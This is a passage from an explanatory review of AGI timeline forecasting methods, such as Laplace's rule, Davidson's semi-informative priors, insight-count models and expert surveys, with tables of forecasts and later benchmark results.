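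The model also counts every insight above the bar equally. *More Insight Timelines* recommended judging the relative importance of insights in a similar list for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Weights would help if a few ideas contribute most of the progress, as Yudkowsky believes. A field that has found 90% of its insights might still have most of its progress ahead if the last few are the most important. But the weights of undiscovered insights would be guesses, like the share of insights already found.

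### Whether insights keep coming at the same pace

Epoch AI called the assumption of linearity key to the model, but said it would be too optimistic if researchers have already found the easiest insights, and too pessimistic if growing investment and better research methods speed up discovery.

AI had far more researchers in 2018 than in the 1950s. If the rate of major insights nevertheless stayed constant, the field's growth may have offset the increasing difficulty of the remaining ideas, as may have happened with mathematical conjectures. The rate would then stay constant only if the field kept growing, which it cannot do for the centuries or millennia in the model's tail. Alternatively, most of the new researchers may have worked on applications and small improvements, in which case the rate might continue without further growth.

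The table shows how the illustrative forecasts shift if the rate was constant until 2020 and changes by a fixed percentage each year afterwards. All waits are in years.

| α | Change in rate per year | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance that AGI ever arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 8 | 75 | 675 | 100% |
| 1 | Grows 3% | 7 | 39 | 102 | 100% |
| 1 | Falls 1% | 9 | 139 | Never | 57% |
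| 0.5 | None | 18 | 225 | 7,425 | 100% |
| 0.5 | Grows 3% | 14 | 68 | 180 | 100% |
| 0.5 | Falls 1% | 19 | Never | Never | 35% |

As in the model of random arrivals, a changing rate mainly affects the late dates. When α is 0.5, growth of 3% a year reduces the 90th percentile from over seven thousand years to less than two hundred. If the rate instead declines by 1% a year, researchers will only ever find as many more insights as they would in 100 years at the 2020 rate, so AGI probably never arrives.

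The forecasting site Metaculus had a question about whether the number of insights would keep growing linearly in 2019. But a few years of new data cannot settle which assumption is right. If major insights arrive at random and average two a year, about one year in seven will have none and another one in seven will have four or more, even if the rate never changes. Growth of 3% a year would raise the average from 2 to only about 2.7 after ten years, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

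## Forecasting from decades without success

With an α of 1, the Median Group's forecast depended on only one historical fact, the age of the field. A forecaster can use that fact alone, without counting insights. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and have not succeeded in any year so far. Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like this into a probability. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, developed the idea much further.

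### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, even after three days, which is far too confident. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

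To apply this to AGI, treat each year as a trial that succeeds with an unknown chance p. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same formula, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). After n failures, the chance that the next m years also fail is therefore

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

and the chance of success in the next year alone is 1/(n + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance for the following year was 1/66. The chance of AGI within 16 years, by 2036, was 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

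This is almost the Median Group's formula with α = 1, and Davidson notes that the two coincide if the trials are very short. He also credits Fallenstein and Mennen with using Laplace's rule in 2013 to argue for a Pareto distribution over when AGI will arrive.

Applied to 1956, before any years of failure, the rule implausibly gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Even the overoptimistic Dartmouth group hoped for much less. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years rises to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed.

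The 20% figure barely depends on whether trials are years or months, because 64 years of failure outweigh the starting assumption. But it is still too high, since the rule uses only those failures as grounds for doubt. People in 1956 already knew that ambitious research usually takes decades. Davidson compares the mistake to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, when most buildings last far longer.

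### A lower starting chance

Davidson's remedy was to let the forecaster choose what Laplace had fixed. The first-trial probability is the chance of success assigned to the first trial, before any failure. The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance. The forecaster also chooses when to start counting and what to count as a trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is

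1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. The "virtual" trials are ones the forecaster imagines having watched before the real trials began. Davidson preferred a first-trial probability of 1/300, which corresponds to one virtual success and 299 virtual failures.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance that the next m trials all fail after n failures is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). If the first-trial probability is 1/300, this is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. That is about a fifth of the previous forecast, which used the same record of failure.

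The 64 years of failure also change the forecast surprisingly little, lowering the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364. If the field had begun in 2020, the chance of success in its first 16 years would have been 5.1%. Davidson concluded that decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. Someone who puts the chance by 2036 at 1% must have started out expecting AGI to take many centuries.

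### Where the starting chance comes from

Nobody can measure a first-trial probability for AGI, so Davidson looked at reference classes, which are groups of cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 |
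| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | If there are ten, fewer than one should arrive in a decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | History may contain only two | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts' study of how long they stay open | About 1/170 |

He gave the most weight to the ambitious technologies, although that list leaves out the fields that failed. He tried to correct for this with his cautious estimate. The conjectures have the best data, but he doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, called all the arguments fairly weak, and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

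A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of success in the first century of effort and 50% in the first 299 years. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is actually the chance of success by 2036 that results from a first-trial probability of 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would have made the chance by 2036 about 15%.

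### Virtual successes and the start date

The number of virtual successes measures how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Suppose the estimated chance of success starts at 1/100 per year and 50 years of failure follow. The yearly chance falls to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson found the drop to 1/600 too large, because 50 failures are not very surprising if each year had a 1% chance of success. He found the drop to 1/105 too small and preferred using between a half and one virtual success.

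As the number of virtual successes grows without limit, the yearly chance of success approaches a constant hazard rate, unaffected by past failures. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is close to what the earlier model of an unknown overall rate gives when 300 years replaces 50.

The start date matters because failures count only from then on. Davidson usually used 1956. He also considered 2000, when a project with a billion dollars could first afford about as much computing power as the brain has, and 1650, when philosophers were trying to represent rational thought in symbols. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036, assuming one virtual success and a 1956 start unless the column heading gives another value.

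| First-trial probability | Standard settings | Half a virtual success | Start in 2000 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 8.0% | 19% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.4% | 12% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The first-trial probability affects the forecast most. Raising it from 1/1,000 to 1/100, Davidson's range, multiplies the standard forecast by six. The other settings change how much the forecaster learns from failure, so they have little effect if the forecaster already expected failure.

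Counting the years without success from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, would lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But far less research happened in an ancient year than in a modern one. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this gives a chance of about 3% by 2036.

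Settings that barely affect the forecast for 2036 can greatly affect forecasts for distant dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort is 3% with one virtual success and 12% with half a virtual success.

### Counting research or computing power instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year with a few dozen. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He justified this with a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology of level A advances at the rate

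dA/dt = δLA^φ

where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ describes how earlier progress affects later research. If φ is below 1, as data on twentieth-century research suggest, A grows as a fixed power of total researcher-years. Each 1% increase in research then raises the level of technology by the same percentage, and Davidson assumed that each such increase has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

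He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. AI had grown by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so each year of AI research contained about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure count as about 159 ordinary years, and the next 16 count as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth lowers the forecast by adding past failures, but it raises the forecast more by adding trials before 2036.

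In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. Between 1956 and 2020, the price of computation fell by a factor of about 10¹¹, and spending on the largest system rose from an assumed $1 to about $4.6 million for GPT-3. Davidson also had to estimate how much computing power was equivalent to a given amount of research. Over seven years, total research had roughly doubled, while better algorithms had reduced the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold. Doubling research therefore seemed equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

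Davidson also tried basing the starting chances on biology, though he acknowledged that this went somewhat beyond the spirit of the method. One version gave AGI a 50% chance by the time developers used as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. Another gave it a 50% chance by the time they used as much as all animal brains performed over the course of evolution, which he took to be about 10¹⁷ times as much. The evolutionary version nevertheless gave a higher chance of AGI by 2036, about 17% against 12%. He had started that version's trials at the amount of computation needed to run a brain for two weeks, which developers had passed only recently, so it counted very few failures. Averaging several such estimates gave 15%.

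### The combined forecast

Davidson gave each version an initial weight and then adjusted the weights to account for AGI not having arrived by 2020. If two versions start with equal weight, and one assigns AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2020 while the other assigns it 1%, the adjustment lowers the weight of the more optimistic version from 50% to 17%. The same adjustment applies to the possibility that AGI can never be built. If that possibility starts with a weight of 20%, and a version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 has the other 80%, the weight on impossibility rises to 23% by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it would rise to 67%, which Davidson took as a reason to avoid first-trial probabilities that high.

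| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per calendar year) | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start in 2000 or later | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
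| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

According to Epoch AI, the central forecast for the probability of AGI passes 10% in about 2044 and is still below 50% in 2100. The probability rises by an average of half a percentage point a year until 2036, but by less than a fifth of a point a year for the rest of the century. Much of this slowdown comes from Davidson's assumptions that, after 2036, spending on the largest systems would stop rising and the number of researchers would grow at only about 4% a year.

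### If AGI needs several achievements

In the model described so far, a single successful trial is enough to produce AGI, so if trials are calendar years, the most likely single year for AGI is 1956. Davidson's extension removes this odd result by requiring several separate achievements, such as human-level vision and human-level planning. Each achievement has its own first-trial probability and its own record of trials. If the achievements are independent, the probability that all of them are complete is the product of their separate probabilities.

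Suppose AGI requires two breakthroughs, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. Each has about a 50% chance of success within a century, so the chance of both is about 25%, the same as for a single breakthrough with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The chance of both in the first year is 1 in 10,000. By 2020, after 64 years, the chance is 39% for each and 15.4% for both. By 2036, after 80 years, the chance of both is 20%. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance that it arrives by 2036 is (20 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4), or 5.4%.

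In the next table, the number of achievements varies while the chance for the first century stays at about 25%. The last three columns are conditional on there being no AGI in 2020.

| Achievements needed | First year | By 2036 | By 2100 | Still no AGI in 3020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.2% | 18% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 5.4% | 23% | 19% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 6.9% | 30% | 14% |

Requiring more achievements moves probability from the earliest and most remote years to the decades in between. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036, even though the task looks harder, because the table holds the chance for the first century fixed, so any probability taken from the early decades goes to later decades of that century. Someone who lowers the chance for the first century because AGI needs so much can also get a lower figure for 2036.

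Davidson also simulated a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It resembles the earlier Erlang model, except that the difficulty of each step is unknown. With ten steps, the yearly chance of success stays low for longer than in the single-achievement model. It exceeds that model's chance after about 50 years of research and then stays within a factor of two of it.

All these results assume that the forecaster knows only that at least one achievement is missing in 2020. The forecast changes greatly if the forecaster can say how many remain. The results below use Laplace's 50% as the starting chance for each achievement.

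| Achievements known to be missing in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

In this method, believing that AGI requires many breakthroughs hardly lowers its chance of arriving in the next 16 years, but knowing that at least three are still missing lowers it about 25-fold, even with a very optimistic starting chance for each. A list of missing breakthroughs such as Russell's would therefore be very informative if its items were necessary and independent. Davidson left out claims about which breakthroughs are missing because he wanted a forecast for people who do not trust them.

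The model makes the strong assumption that the achievements are independent. Even if researchers had completed 997 of 1,000, the model would treat the last three as no easier than if they had completed none. In practice, rapid success on most of a problem is usually evidence about how hard the rest is.

### Whether a "first trial" means anything

Readers of the Epoch AI guide argued about the method's foundations in the comments on a forum copy, *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*. One denied that AGI has a clear first trial, let alone one whose probability of success could sensibly apply to every later trial. The reader argued that early attempts at an invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes likely only once the prerequisites are in place.

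Someone replied with the example of Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament. Edison tested thousands of plant materials, each about equally likely to work, and could have succeeded on his first attempt if he had started with carbonized cotton thread. The critic answered that Edison was working at the end of the light bulb's development, and that inventors in ancient Greece would have failed however many of them tried. Humphry Davy had made a short-lived electric light early in the nineteenth century, and someone patented an incandescent bulb about 40 years before Edison's.

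Each account fits part of the history of the light bulb. A constant chance of success per trial describes Edison's search fairly well, but not the centuries before it. Applying it to AGI from 1956 onwards assumes that researchers have been in a position like Edison's throughout, but if McCarthy was right about the missing ideas, their position was closer to that of the ancient Greeks.

Davidson agreed that AI research is not literally a series of identical trials, but argued that his forecast doesn't depend on that assumption. A forecaster can instead choose a distribution for the total effort AGI will take, such as one with a 25% chance of success within a century and a long tail afterwards. The figure of 1/300 is then only a compact way to write that judgment, not a claim about what could have happened in 1956. He expected any reasonable distribution with the same chance for the first century,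 the same response to failure and the same growth in effort to give a chance by 2036 within a factor of two of his. The versions with several achievements, where the chance starts near zero, support this. He did not consider the argument conclusive because he had tried only a few alternatives.

This addresses the complaint about the word "trial" better than the complaint about evidence. Someone still has to decide that a 25% chance in a century was a sensible expectation in 1956, and the reference classes allow anything from about 9% to 50%. The method therefore relies on judgment as much as Hanson's survey does, although the judgment is about the history of technology instead of the distance to human-level ability.

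### What the years since 2021 can show

Davidson forecast AGI from the viewpoint of an imaginary person isolated since 1956, who received only yearly reports on the inputs to AI research and the news that AGI had not arrived. He admitted that this makes the forecast too high for the first few years, because anyone could see that the AI systems of 2020 were not close to AGI. For readers who wanted to rule out those years, he recalculated assuming no AGI by 2025, which lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

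That assumption has since come true under his definition of AGI, which also requires the programs to cost no more than a human doing the same task. Most of the fall comes from having 11 years left instead of 16, which alone would reduce 8% to 5.5%. With calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the five extra failures lower the yearly chance only slightly, from 1/364 to 1/369.

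A few years without AGI therefore cannot show whether Davidson's forecast is more accurate than one several times higher or lower. Improvements in AI systems, however large, cannot count for or against the forecast either, because the method excludes them. The forecast can change with the growth of research and spending, and more spending raises it even if the resulting systems disappoint. The version based on computing power gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and a 20% chance if it costs $100 billion.

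A better test would apply the method to many technologies at once. Davidson suggested listing the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century, making a forecast for each, and checking whether the share that arrived on time roughly matched the forecasts.

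## How the forecasts compare and what makes them flat

Forecasters defined their targets differently, so the figures in the next table are only roughly comparable. Epoch AI compiled the probabilities for the three models and estimated some of them from fitted curves. The survey medians come from AI Impacts.

| Forecast | Made in | Target | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
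| Median Group's insight model | 2018 | AGI, once researchers have found every insight it needs | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
| Davidson's succession model | 2021 | Programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Extrapolation from Hanson's survey | 2012–2017 | Human-level ability in the median subfield | – | – | – | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, fractional progress | 2016 | Human-level ability in the median subfield | – | – | – | 2056 |
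| 2016 survey, direct question | 2016 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | – | – | – | 2056 |
| Cotra's compute-based model | 2020 | Transformative AI, powerful enough to reshape the economy | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |

Cotra's model, included here for contrast, is based on computation instead of a count of breakthroughs. She used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. She then forecast when developers could afford that much, as hardware became cheaper, algorithms improved and spending rose. The AI Futures Project gives her median as 2050 instead of 2052.

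The three models' forecasts differ much less for the near future than for the whole century. The highest probability is twice the lowest by 2030 and five times the lowest by 2100.

### A distribution or a spread of answers

The table has gaps because naive extrapolation gives one date per answer and no probabilities. The year 2392 is the middle date from Hanson's experts. Their other dates range from the past to almost 4,000 years ahead because they rated their subfields so differently, and this range doesn't measure how likely AGI is in any given century. A forecaster who treated the 15 usable answers as equally likely dates for AGI would have to accept a 13% chance that it already existed, because two of the experts described subfields that had reached human level long before.

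In the table, the direct question in 2016 also gives only one point per person, the year with a 50% chance. Like the dates Ford collected, the median of 40 years does not show how sure anyone was.

A survey that asks each respondent for dates at several probabilities can separate individual uncertainty from disagreement between respondents. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015) discusses one in which Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most cited living AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers covered a fairly narrow range, with 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2070 for 90%, but the standard deviation was 110 years for the 50% dates and 342 years for the 90% dates. A few very late answers pulled the average 90% date to 2168, almost a century after the median.

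Combining such answers can create a long tail that few of the experts expected. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* compares averaging the experts' probabilities, as earlier analysts had done, with taking the median. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 99%, 95% and 10%. The median is 95%, but the average is 68%, which leaves a 32% chance of a later date, nearly all of it due to the third expert. AI Impacts chose the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether applied to probabilities or to years, but considered the average reasonable too.

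### Which assumptions flatten each forecast

Several assumptions can make a forecast late or flat, and the methods do not share all of them.

| Assumption | Insight model | Succession model | Hanson's extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown total | Yes: AGI may need thousands of times as many insights as researchers have found | Yes: an unknown chance per trial amounts to an unknown total effort | No: each expert's percentage implies a total |
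| Unknown rate | No: the model fits a steady rate to the past | Yes: the chance per trial is unknown | No: each answer implies a rate |
| Constant pace | Yes | Only when trials are calendar years | Yes |
| No intermediate signs | Yes: finding an insight does not reveal how many remain | Yes: the only result that counts is whether AGI has arrived | No: experts judge the distance covered |
| Funding and computing power left out | Yes | No, in two of the three versions | Yes, except through their effect on the past pace |

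In the succession model, the unknown total and the unknown rate describe the same uncertainty. Hanson's forecast is late simply because his experts gave small percentages and his formula holds the pace constant.

Cotra was also extremely uncertain about the total computation required, with estimates from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. But her forecast is far less flat than those of the insight and succession models, because she expected available computing power to grow exponentially. If it grew tenfold every four years, each extra factor of ten in the requirement would add four years to the wait, and developers would cross the whole range in 112 years. If they instead accumulated computation at a constant rate, each extra factor of ten would make the wait about ten times as long.

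Cotra's forecast is narrower partly because she extrapolated inputs that people already understood. Epoch AI suggested that the long tails of the other models most likely correspond to futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Someone who takes McCarthy's view would say that Cotra gave those futures too little weight.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table gives illustrative waits in years from 2020. Each row changes one assumption in the model named above it. The rows for the insight model start from the pessimistic prior (α = 0.25) that nearly reproduces Epoch AI's summary.

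| Assumption | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insight model, constant rate** | **39** | **1,125** | **About 750,000** |
| Future rate equally likely to be half or double | 34 | About 1,170 | About 800,000 |
| Rate grows 3% a year | 26 | 118 | 334 |
| AGI needs at most ten times the insights already found | 15 | 126 | 481 |
| Researchers have already found at least half | 5 | 29 | 64 |
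| **Succession model, calendar years, first-trial probability 1/300** | **40** | **363** | **3,267** |
| First-trial probability 1/100 | 18 | 163 | 1,467 |
| Half a virtual success instead of one | 50 | 640 | About 21,000 |
| Failures count only from 2000 | 35 | 319 | 2,871 |

In the insight model, uncertainty about the future rate of insights has very little effect on the forecast, because the prior already includes far more uncertainty about the total number needed. Putting an upper limit on that total shortens the median about ninefold and the 90th percentile more than a thousandfold. Growth in the rate of 3% a year has a similar effect, even with the same prior. The forecast therefore has a tail of many thousands of years only if the total is very uncertain and the rate hardly grows.

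In the succession model, the number of virtual successes mostly affects the tail. Halving it adds ten years to the 10th percentile but makes the 90th more than six times as late. Nobody has evidence that would distinguish one virtual success from half of one, and Davidson wrote that he had no strong intuitions about probabilities so far out.

Counting research instead of years brings a forecast's early dates forward but can make very late dates much more likely. If a trial is a 1% increase in total research, a field of constant size completes fewer trials every year, because each year adds a smaller percentage to the total. Davidson calculated that if the number of researchers grew by 4.3% a year for 150 years and then stopped growing, the chance that AGI would take more than 10,000 years of effort would be 51%, compared with 3% when trials are calendar years.

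The forecasts based on Hanson's experts depend most on the assumption of a constant pace. If the pace doubled every decade, waits of centuries would become waits of decades.

### The case for wide error bars

Muehlhauser defended wide forecasts in *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 MIRI article. He began with a conversation in which Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Muehlhauser knew of no method that could settle the disagreement. Experts get no feedback on such forecasts, and nobody had found a measure of software progress that was both steady enough to extrapolate and useful for predicting when AGI would arrive.

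Muehlhauser used mathematics to illustrate how unpredictable insights are. In the early 1920s David Hilbert reportedly said that his whole audience would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental. Hilbert, one of the best mathematicians of his time, had the order backwards. The transcendence proof came within a few years, the proof of Fermat's last theorem came in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

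Muehlhauser added that outside events could speed up or slow down the research, including the end of Moore's law, the collapse of society, a decision not to build such machines and a breakthrough in neuroscience. He also listed a tipping point after which governments or companies would race to build AI. Two years later he wrote that this had arguably been happening when he wrote the article. He cited Russell's estimate that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began. A forecast that leaves out funding cannot account for such a change.

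He concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or that it was more than 100 years away. He wrote in the article for MIRI that anyone who was confident of either "is pretending to know too much".

This standard also excludes some of the flat forecasts. Davidson's central forecast gives at least a 75% chance that AGI will take more than a century from 2021 or never arrive. The corresponding figure for the insight model, counting from 2018, is over 80%. Cotra's forecast passes both of Muehlhauser's tests. Ignorance can justify spreading probability over early and late dates, but ignorance alone does not justify putting most of it after 2100, which is a fairly confident claim about this century.

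### Objections to the flat forecasts

One objection is that the forecaster creates the tail by choosing a prior. In the forum discussion *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a reader was still tempted to use Laplace's rule. Davidson replied that if someone using the rule starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, the failures up to 2020 raise that chance to over 90% and leave less than a 2% chance of AGI by 2036. Lowering the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year of research, to 1/100 more than triples the forecast for 2036, to about 6%.

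The mathematical form of a prior also limits which opinions a forecaster can express. Suppose someone knows that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ operations and is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. Davidson found that if the model treats each tenfold increase as a trial and assumes one virtual success, this person must put over 50% on AGI arriving by 10²³ operations. The distribution has such a long tail that leaving only 10% of the probability beyond 10⁴⁰ puts most of the rest near 10²⁰. He recommended a different distribution for anyone who believes in such an upper limit. His model also cannot express the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070.

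A more damaging complaint is that the models leave out the evidence people already have about how close AGI is. Davidson listed this among his method's weaknesses and acknowledged that some people consider this evidence the most important they have. He intended the result as a starting point for readers to adjust.

Computer chess shows how useful such evidence can be. At the 1989 world computer chess championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. Thirteen guessed years from 1992 to 1995, one correctly guessed 1997, twenty-eight guessed years from 1998 to 2056, and one guessed never. Chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades, and according to the MIRI article, forecasters such as Kurzweil who simply extended the trend were almost exactly right. A model based only on the fact that no program had yet won could not have used this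 trend. Muehlhauser would reply that AGI had no equivalent of a chess rating.

People who forecast without an explicit model usually gave earlier dates than those from the insight and succession models. In Epoch AI's review, the medians of five such forecasts ranged from 2039 to 2060. Epoch AI thought these forecasters had probably relied on recent progress in machine learning and trends in research inputs. That would explain their earlier dates, but it doesn't show that they were right to rely on this evidence.

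### How much weight the models received

In 2022, eight Epoch AI staff members rated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Epoch scaled each person's ratings to add up to 1, then averaged them.

| Model | Average weight | Range across staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's compute-based model | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Davidson's succession model | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
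| Phase transitions, based on past changes in economic growth | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Insight model | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |

The staff generally preferred an inside view based on computing power and algorithms, which explains Cotra's high weight. It does not explain why the insight model received so much less weight than Davidson's, since Epoch AI classed both as outside views. Nor do the insight model's late dates, since the phase transitions model gave AGI similar chances, 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100, and received five times the weight. Epoch AI gave no separate reason for the insight model's rating, though it noted in its review that the model was sensitive to the prior and that its assumption of a constant rate was doubtful.

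Using these weights, Epoch AI calculated a combined median of 2089 and a 90th percentile of 3022. The three outside-view models had 47% of the weight, which was enough to lengthen the tail by centuries. The result depends heavily on the weights. Swapping the weights of Cotra's model and the insight model would lower the chance of AGI by 2050 from 27% to about 11%.

### Early dates in a flat forecast

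A flat forecast can still give early dates a real chance. The insight model puts the median date for AGI after the year 3000 but gives a 1 in 25 chance of AGI by 2030. In that model and in the calendar-year version of Davidson's, the most likely single year for AGI is always the next one. These early probabilities are weakly supported, because neither model accounts for how far existing systems are from AGI.

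Forecasters who do consider it can also end up with broad distributions. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) argued that lasting disagreement among experts justifies one. He was forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He put 80% of his probability between 3 and 100 years away, with a median of 2038 and about a 1 in 5 chance within five years. He thought this uncertainty did not justify planning only for the later dates, just as a mayor would be wrong to ignore a 20% chance that a volcano beside the town will erupt next year.

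## How the lists and estimates have fared since 2020

Most researchers who listed missing breakthroughs gave no dates, so we can't score their timing, but we can check which of the listed abilities AI systems have since gained. The table covers seven items that recur on the lists. Many of the recent figures come from two nonprofits: ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI, and METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. "Met" means systems match people on the measure, not that they have the ability in every sense the original author intended.

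| Item | Claim before 2020 | Measure and latest value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Machines understood language only superficially (Russell) | GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for reading and writing in 2025 | Met |
| Analogy and abstraction | Networks transferred poorly to new situations (Marcus) | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 | Met |
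| Models of cause and effect | Programs did not model how the things they observed came about (Lake and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in September 2026 | Partly met |
| Learning from few examples | A program needed 924 hours to play a game badly that people learned in minutes (Lake and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels | Partly met |
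| Long-range planning | Machines could not plan at many levels of abstraction (Russell) | Tasks of at least 16 hours, with 50% success, in May 2026 | Partly met |
| Continual learning | Learning a second task erased the first (Hassabis and colleagues) | GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for storing long-term memories in 2025 | Unmet |
| Handling objects | No robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house (Wozniak) | No score that compares robots with people across ordinary tasks | Not measurable |

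### Language and abstraction

Russell's guess that researchers would figure out language in the 2020s, though not perfectly, has held up well. The score for reading and writing comes from tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, not from OpenAI. Systems did well earlier on one test of common sense, the pronoun problems called Winograd schemas, which a researcher on Yudkowsky's panel had expected to stay out of reach for two years. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports that several systems had passed 90% by 2019. The paper, which Marcus co-wrote, did not conclude that the systems had acquired common sense.

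The ARC-AGI puzzles test abstraction more directly. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, noted that scores on the first version had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% in November 2026.

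ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions. Players have to find out the goal and what each action does. People can solve all of the games, while the leading models of early 2026 solved almost none.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | ARC Prize's test |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | ARC Prize's test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official software, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action |
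| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard software, which keeps notes the model chooses to save |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long histories |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Not listed beside the score |

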